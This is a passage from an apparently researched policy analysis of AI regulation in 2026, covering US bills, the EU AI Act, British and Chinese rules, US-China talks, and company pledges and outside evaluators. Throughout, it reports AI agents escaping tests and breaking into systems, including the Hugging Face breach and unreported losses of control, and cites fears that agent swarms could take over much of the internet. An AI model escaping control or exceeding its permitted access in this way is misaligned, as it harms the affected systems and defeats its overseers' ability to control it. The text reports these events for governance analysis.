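By then, the sponsors had narrowed the ban on state laws to catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. They had also cut the deadline for reporting most critical incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office attributed the narrower ban to seven weeks of feedback. Public Knowledge, which had been critical of the bill, then endorsed it. The endorsement is good evidence that critics had influence, because it came after the text changed in the direction they had asked for.

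The Hugging Face breach explains much less of the July text. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the breach in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). But OpenAI had disclosed its part in the breach only two days earlier, too late to have prompted most of the work on the bill.

Trahan outlined the third version on 19 November, 16 days after the midterms. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so the federal rules would become a floor for the states instead of a ceiling. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and the full text was still unpublished.

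The election probably made this version possible by adding Democratic votes in the House. Trahan will no longer need Republican support to pass a bill, but she will need Democrats who dislike preemption, such as Ted Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal ceiling.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 23 July | In two House committees; Trahan rewriting it |
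| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | 23 and 24 September | In one committee in each chamber |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | 10 November | In two House committees |

The American AI Security Act would make the government's voluntary reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to evaluate it, extendable by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This partly addresses the administration's concern about delay, but a dangerous model could be released because the agency lacked the staff to evaluate it in time.

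In September, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was also preparing a bill on nuclear and biological threats, and Cruz said he hoped to make progress on it with her. His interest mattered because he chaired the committee that would handle such a bill and had been the leading Senate supporter of the moratorium.

### Why Congress had passed no frontier safety law

The FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts were introduced only 164 days before that Congress ended, and members spent much of that period campaigning. By comparison, Kefauver's drug bill had been before Congress for 15 months when the thalidomide story reached the front page. This lack of time explains why Congress failed to act after the summer's incidents, but not why it had failed to act before them. A bipartisan House task force had published its recommendations on AI in 2024, and Congress passed no law on frontier safety in the following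 year and a half.

The dispute over preemption explains more. Many companies want a federal law mainly because it would replace state laws, so they have little reason to support one that leaves stricter state laws in place. Unions, consumer groups and many state legislators would rather have no federal law than one that weakens the states. Each side can therefore prefer the status quo to the other's bill, even if both want some federal rules. At a panel on 1 December, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts between state and federal law. This would give the industry more consistent rules, but they would be as strict as those of the strictest state.

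Committees slowed agreement. As a single bill, the June draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee cleared those in its area in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety provisions went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A select committee on AI could bring the work together. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, would not rule one out, but in November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee, but the Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, had not taken a position.

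Industry lobbying probably worked more by changing the details of bills than by opposing them openly. OpenAI and other companies publicly welcomed oversight but sometimes warned privately against measures they considered too burdensome, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a September Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Anthropic often disagreed with the rest of the industry. Business was divided too. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt catastrophically risky models. Private warnings leave little evidence, so nobody outside the meetings can say how many provisions lawmakers dropped because of them.

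President Trump's opposition may have mattered a great deal even though no frontier safety bill reached him to veto. Republican leaders controlled both chambers and had little reason to schedule a bill that would embarrass him. Trump did not oppose every measure, and had said that he favoured kill switches. One AI law that did pass, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, suggests what the frontier safety bills lacked. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The victims were easy to identify, Trump supported the bill, and it did not require states to give up their own AI laws.

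Congress also moved faster on data centres than on frontier models. On 9 November, six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that includes protections against higher electricity bills from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election, but the vote is consistent with the dislike of data centres that voters expressed in the exit polls.

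### What Congress can do under a president who can veto

On 19 November, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to draft and endorse bills, and to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members soon after an incident, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). A caucus is a voluntary group of members, so it cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. It could still help build the shared understanding of the problem that political will requires.

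Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Moran, a co-chair, is an eighth Republican. The Democrats include Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters, who all signed a 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Peters's position may not have changed much, because he now supports a national standard in place of "a fifty-state patchwork". Khanna has clearly moved further, since he co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence.

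Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. If all eight Republicans in the caucus return in January and vote to override, the House would still be up to 23 votes short.

Democrats could instead attach a safety measure to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, so that he would have to accept the measure or reject the whole bill. This would still take at least four Republican votes in the Senate if the minority tried to block it. A narrow measure, such as incident reporting or a kill switch, has a better chance than a ban on superintelligence, because Trump could sign it without reversing his position on speed. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center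 for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though he doubted this would satisfy their voters. That framework leaves out human control, so following his advice might not solve the problem.

Congress does not need the president's signature to investigate. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies and question their executives under oath, and they plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They could demand details of the losses of control that OpenAI reported to California but did not publish. A subpoena could give legislators evidence where they have so far had to rely on the companies' own accounts, though it would not stop a model.

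The new majority can also block preemption without any Republican votes. Stricter state laws would then survive unless the administration defeated them in court. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so public pressure may be tested in state capitals sooner than in Congress.

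## Lawmaking in Europe, the United Kingdom and China, and talks between governments

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by December 2026, but American developers already had to obey one abroad, the European Union's AI Act, which had imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic spent part of the autumn answering the European Commission's questions about their agents. Britain's government had promised binding rules in 2024 but still had no AI bill. China, without any electoral pressure, wrote rules for human-like chatbots and brought them into effect in under seven months.

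### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It would have set strict duties for systems that screened job applicants but none for the maker of a model that could write an essay, a program or a phishing email. When member states began to discuss such models, Google and Microsoft argued that the duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose.

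ChatGPT's release in November 2022 weakened that argument, because millions of people were soon using one model for many purposes. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a text that placed duties on model makers. Campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute had asked for these duties. An association of small technology firms had too, because its members build products on other companies' models and did not want to be held responsible for faults they could not inspect. More than 150 executives, including some from Renault and Airbus, signed a letter opposing Parliament's text.

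Governments with a national developer to protect resisted most strongly. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model makers follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France had Mistral, which a former French digital minister was advising, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators refused. Under the compromise of December 2023, every maker of a general-purpose model has to document it, but only the makers of the most powerful models have safety duties. Probably no European model had reached the computing threshold for these duties at the time, so France and Germany could accept the rule without much immediate burden on their own companies.

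### How the Omnibus postponed human oversight

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their complaint was reasonable because the technical standards for complying were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. More than 120 civil society groups and unions objected that the package would weaken people's rights.

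The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Parliament and the member states made those deadlines the fixed start dates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before companies would have had to comply. Article 14, on human oversight, was delayed along with the other high-risk duties, so the delay is not evidence that anyone opposed oversight in particular. Hospitals and employers will still wait at least 16 months longer for the law to require a stop button in the high-risk systems they use.

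The same law added bans, which applied from 2 December 2026, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of people who had not consented. Legislators moved faster when the victims were easy to identify, as with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States.

The Commission has kept gathering information on general-purpose models during the delay, and the Omnibus left the duties for these models on schedule. This is some evidence against the view that the industry had captured the process, though companies got most of the delay they had asked for.

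### The Commission's first use of its powers

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

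In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. It had received the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that officials planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company or ordered a model off the market.

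A formal case would probably depend on whether the Act covers an unreleased model. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this dispute. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law would apply to a failed test only after it had harmed somebody. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a broader argument, that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court accepted it, the Commission could act against careless testing before an agent escaped.

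Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, suspects that some companies' warnings about their own products are marketing. She also said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so fining OpenAI or Anthropic could start a trade dispute. That risk gives the Commission a reason to accept promises from the companies instead.

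### Britain's promise of binding rules

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass almost any law it wanted. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's programme, repeated the aim in vaguer words. The government then turned to attracting investment in AI and did not introduce a bill to regulate it.

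Voters still supported regulating AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. They found that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 87% supported making developers prove their systems were safe before release. Ministers may have guessed that few people would change their vote over the issue.

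The incidents of 2026 revived the subject. In a speech on 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even incident reporting was only under consideration, and it might apply to operators of essential services rather than AI companies.

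Her first point soon needed qualifying. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government that month proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill already before the House of Lords. The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Adding a clause to an existing bill is much faster than starting a new one, but the clause gets less scrutiny, so this is a poor way to create such a broad power.

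*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as opposition politics.

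Britain's experience with testing shows why the committee wants legal powers. The country's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government bodies that evaluate frontier models, but it depends on companies' cooperation. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models, and the institute had only recently resumed testing when Narayan spoke, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could make access a condition of selling in Britain, though a developer might then release its newest models elsewhere first.

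Britain passed the first of the four tests of political will, since the governing party could outvote everyone else. It did badly on commitment. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that elected governments must shape AI's future (Cyprus Mail, *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, 2026), but a date for a bill would be better evidence. Britain also lacked an agreed solution. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go.

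### Fast rules in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can issue binding measures with other ministries, without a vote in the legislature. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. On 27 December 2025 it published draft rules on human-like AI services, meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect 200 days later, on 15 July 2026.

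The December draft would have required providers to:

- tell users that they are talking to a machine, and remind them again after two hours of continuous use;
- watch for signs of emotional dependence and intervene;
- have a person take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide;
- get a guardian's consent before offering a child emotional companionship;
- let users leave easily, without the chatbot trying to keep them;
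- undergo a security assessment once they reach a million registered users.

The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before the rules' deadline.

Chinese officials listen to outsiders, but the regulator decides whose objections count. The 2023 draft rules for AI services would have made providers guarantee that generated content was true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that does not offer services to the public. A Chinese mother who thinks the chatbot rules are too weak can send in a comment, but she cannot vote the regulator out and would risk punishment if she organized a large campaign against it. The 2023 rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the officials who protect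 users from manipulative chatbots also limit what those chatbots may tell users about the government.

The state therefore has strong control over companies, but citizens have little control over it. The rules on human-like services also do not cover agents that escape a test, and a developer could comply with every item in the list and still be unable to stop its own model.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

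AI companies sell across borders, so governments have also tried to agree on common rules. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below limits that each company would set for itself. In February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In February 2026, more than 80 countries and organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

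Wider agreement at these meetings came with weaker demands. None of the declarations is binding, and each host could choose a theme that suited it. The meetings still had practical results, as the Bletchley summit led to regular scientific assessments of AI risks and several governments set up testing institutes.

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Two months after the briefing, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

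Burnham has proposed going ahead with whichever countries agree. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a coalition could require safety tests for any model sold in its members' markets, but it could not stop a company from training and using a model only in the United States or China.

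### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China discussed AI in September during trade talks led by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue, which would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Bessent later said the two sides would share testing methods and be able to warn each other quickly of a serious incident. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

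Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The second wording is narrower, because a single drone strike is a military decision but perhaps not a major operation. No written statement from the meeting included the agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention a military agreement. Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, had got something narrower but firmer from Xi in November 2024, when the White House announced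 in writing that both leaders wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The dialogue was a separate meeting. Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. It is unclear whether they met that day and, if so, what they agreed. Relations were tense by then, because the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November and Beijing had objected.

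An alert channel between governments is worth having even without limits on AI. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, the Chinese government could mistake it for an attack by the US government. A prompt call could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had noticed the break-in and told the US government. OpenAI could not have done this during the days when it did not know where its agents were.

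### What a binding agreement would have to verify

A treaty that limited training would need inspectors to find large collections of chips. Suppose it banned training runs above 10^26 operations. A chip like Nvidia's H200 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, but perhaps only 40% of that in practice.

- One chip in 90 days: 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.
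- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000.

A country with a million such chips could hide a banned run by concealing about 3% of them, or less than 1% if the run took a year. Inspectors would therefore need to see manufacturers' sales records as well as visit data centres. A site with 32,000 chips also draws tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone able to check the electricity supply.

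Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips they had found were doing, since the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of a model's weights. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the snapshots. Each government would have to trust that inspectors were not stealing the models for the other.

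Counting chips would not have revealed the Hugging Face breach, because running agents in a test takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Enforcing a rule against careless testing would require access to companies' logs, and even METR and Redwood got only partial access. The military agreement would be even harder to check. A weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step by changing the software after an inspection. Even if the step stayed, an officer with ten seconds to decide might approve whatever the machine recommended. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

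### What comparisons between countries can show

| Measure | First draft or promise | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU Omnibus, delaying high-risk duties | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| UK binding rules on frontier developers | June 2024 | Not by December 2026 | Over 29 months so far |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | December 2025 | July 2026 | Under 7 months |

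Speed is a poor measure of these governments' political will. The Omnibus mainly moved dates and relaxed duties, which is easier than creating new ones, and the Chinese rules cover only one kind of product. The countries also differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. Britain's single-party government, its large AI laboratory (Google DeepMind) or its close dependence on the United States could each explain why it has no law. In China, journalists cannot freely campaign for a rule, so the lack of a visible campaign is weak evidence of what people want.

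Comparing the same political system at different times avoids some of these problems. The EU had the same institutions before and after ChatGPT, yet its position on general-purpose models changed a great deal within a year. Labour promised a law in opposition but did not introduce one in government, although polls had, if anything, shifted in favour of the law. Public opinion therefore cannot explain the retreat, but the government's wish for investment and good relations with Washington could.

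In the summer of 2026, governments everywhere learned of the same break-ins at about the same time. Within three months the Commission was questioning the companies under an existing law, while the British government had to add a clause to a cyber security bill and members of Congress had to start with new bills. Having a law in place before the crisis seems to have mattered more than the level of public concern during it. The Commission also had less to lose, since neither company was European.

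## How companies have responded to public and employee pressure

In 2026 most governments had no law that could make an AI company slow down, so people who wanted restraint also pressured the companies directly. In an early attempt in March 2023, thousands of researchers and executives signed an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none stopped. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5, but he was correcting a claim about its plans rather than agreeing to a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

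Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the idea was premature. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers would not have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach them much about how dangerous models behave. The signatories also had no leverage over developers that refused. Later campaigns involved people who could block a product, sue, resign or cancel a subscription.

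### Grok's image tools

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared nearly undressed. On 9 January, X limited the tool on its platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced his own investigation, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

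Public anger prompted regulators to act, but the timing suggests that the regulators won the larger concession. xAI's first change let paying users carry on. The second came five days later, after two countries had cut off access and a third had begun an investigation. The second change also required little of xAI, which gave up one use of one feature and kept the model. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it would often still make sexualized images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

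### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

State attorneys general got much more from OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted a structure that would make raising money easier. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, OpenAI's original December 2024 proposal left the nonprofit to do philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that, after a review of more than a year, Attorney General Kathy Jennings would not object to a revised plan. California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a parallel agreement.

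The two officials obtained several terms:

- The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the directors of the for-profit company, and it must give the attorney general advance notice of major governance changes, as Mondaq summarizes the Delaware terms.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests, according to the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025).
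- The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a product, and within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also sit on the company's board, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Jennings's office and California's would monitor the company every quarter, and she told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to.

The attorneys general succeeded because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure. The company is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California. Both states supervise charities, and a lawsuit from either could have delayed the restructuring for years. Campaigners, some of them former OpenAI employees, supplied arguments and publicity but had no power to withhold consent.

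Critics doubted that the terms of OpenAI's deal with California would change much. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates described several ways the for-profit company could end up in charge of the nonprofit that nominally controls it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

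Events in 2026 gave his view some support. The safety committee had the right to control both safety procedures and releases, yet OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach with reduced safeguards. When California sued in November, it named both the company and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as defendants. The suit's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so Bonta was relying on general law rather than the terms he had negotiated. He sued even though the industry had become very valuable to the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

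### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Customers can put pressure on a company by leaving it. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Trump administration had just broken with Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A campaign called QuitGPT, already under way, urged people to cancel ChatGPT. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before, while new downloads fell 13%. Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

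On 2 March, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was adding a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The speed of the change suggests that the public reaction mattered, but nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of employee pressure. Employees at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and an employer may worry more about losing researchers than subscribers.

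The 295% figure also sounds larger than it is, because it compares one day with the day before. If Americans normally removed the app 20,000 times a day, the increase would be 59,000 removals, or about one for every 15,000 of the 900 million people who, by OpenAI's count, used ChatGPT each week. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription. The boycott probably hurt OpenAI more by creating bad publicity and helping a competitor than by reducing its income.

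### How Anthropic's pledge to pause weakened

Companies also make voluntary commitments. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that were too risky until they had adequate safeguards. Other developers adopted similar policies.

Anthropic loosened its safety policy well before 2026. In the first version, the company promised to define each level of safeguards before releasing a model that needed the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without publicly defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old promise, and that its current policy specified which abilities would require the fourth level.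 The change was public, but readers had to find it in a marked-up document linked from the company's list of policy versions.

The February 2026 version went much further, dropping the pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now promised to hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests had not given the clear danger signals it had expected in 2023, that no single company could implement some safeguards alone, and that governments had not stepped in. Anthropic was describing the position of the developer that pauses alone in the two-developer payoff example, which gets the worst result.

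Critics reply that a promise of restraint matters most when the race is close, and that Anthropic's new version no longer requires restraint in that case. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure, including regular risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that speeds up AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought its sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about the overall risk. Outside reviewers can make this kind of criticism only if the company publishes its argument. But a failed safety case, which was supposed to stop a model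 under the old policy, may only embarrass the company under the new one.

Some pauses are possible despite competition. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in August, six months after dropping the pledge, but the pause was brief and came after its own models' break-ins.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay and linked to the letter's website. Altman agreed with him the same day, and on 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump.

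| Call or promise | What it commits a company to | Who can check | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July | Nothing, since employees cannot bind their employer | Nobody | Amodei took up its call |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators; a slower pace depends on other companies and governments | METR, subject to redactions | METR staff working inside Anthropic |
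| Altman's pledge, 12 September | OpenAI will also admit evaluators with employee-like access | Assessors, within scopes agreed with OpenAI | Four agreements for short pilots with less access |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor each company chooses | OpenAI counts its four pilots towards it |

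Employees probably influenced Amodei, though he gives other reasons. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that he wrote the essay after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about existential threats from AI. Amodei cites the Hugging Face breach and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

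In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes how employees' preferences spread from one company to another. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters in recruitment. He also objects that Anthropic is at the same time pulling its rivals into a faster race for superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead makes a company's example more powerful but also accelerates the field.

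Amodei's proposal in the September essay is more modest than its title might suggest. He wants companies to take enough time to make models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, but he does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of his three steps, Anthropic promised to take only the first, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is an agreement with authoritarian governments.

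Other executives supported the general idea but promised little. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities out of public products. Limiting public products would not prevent break-ins like those of the summer, which happened before release. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused a slowdown and that China's Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

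There was little sign of a slower pace by December. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October. That estimate must partly reflect work done before the essay, so it does not prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice, but it does not suggest that the company had slowed down either.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise to admit evaluators is easier to check than a promise to go slower. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had desks and computers at Anthropic, with access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object publicly to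 a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

These terms are much better than the control companies usually have over outside reviewers, and Anthropic seems to have accepted them under pressure. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The right to object did not let the public see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November report.

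Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own criteria exclude evaluators who depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the managers in charge of that client may still be reluctant to lose it.

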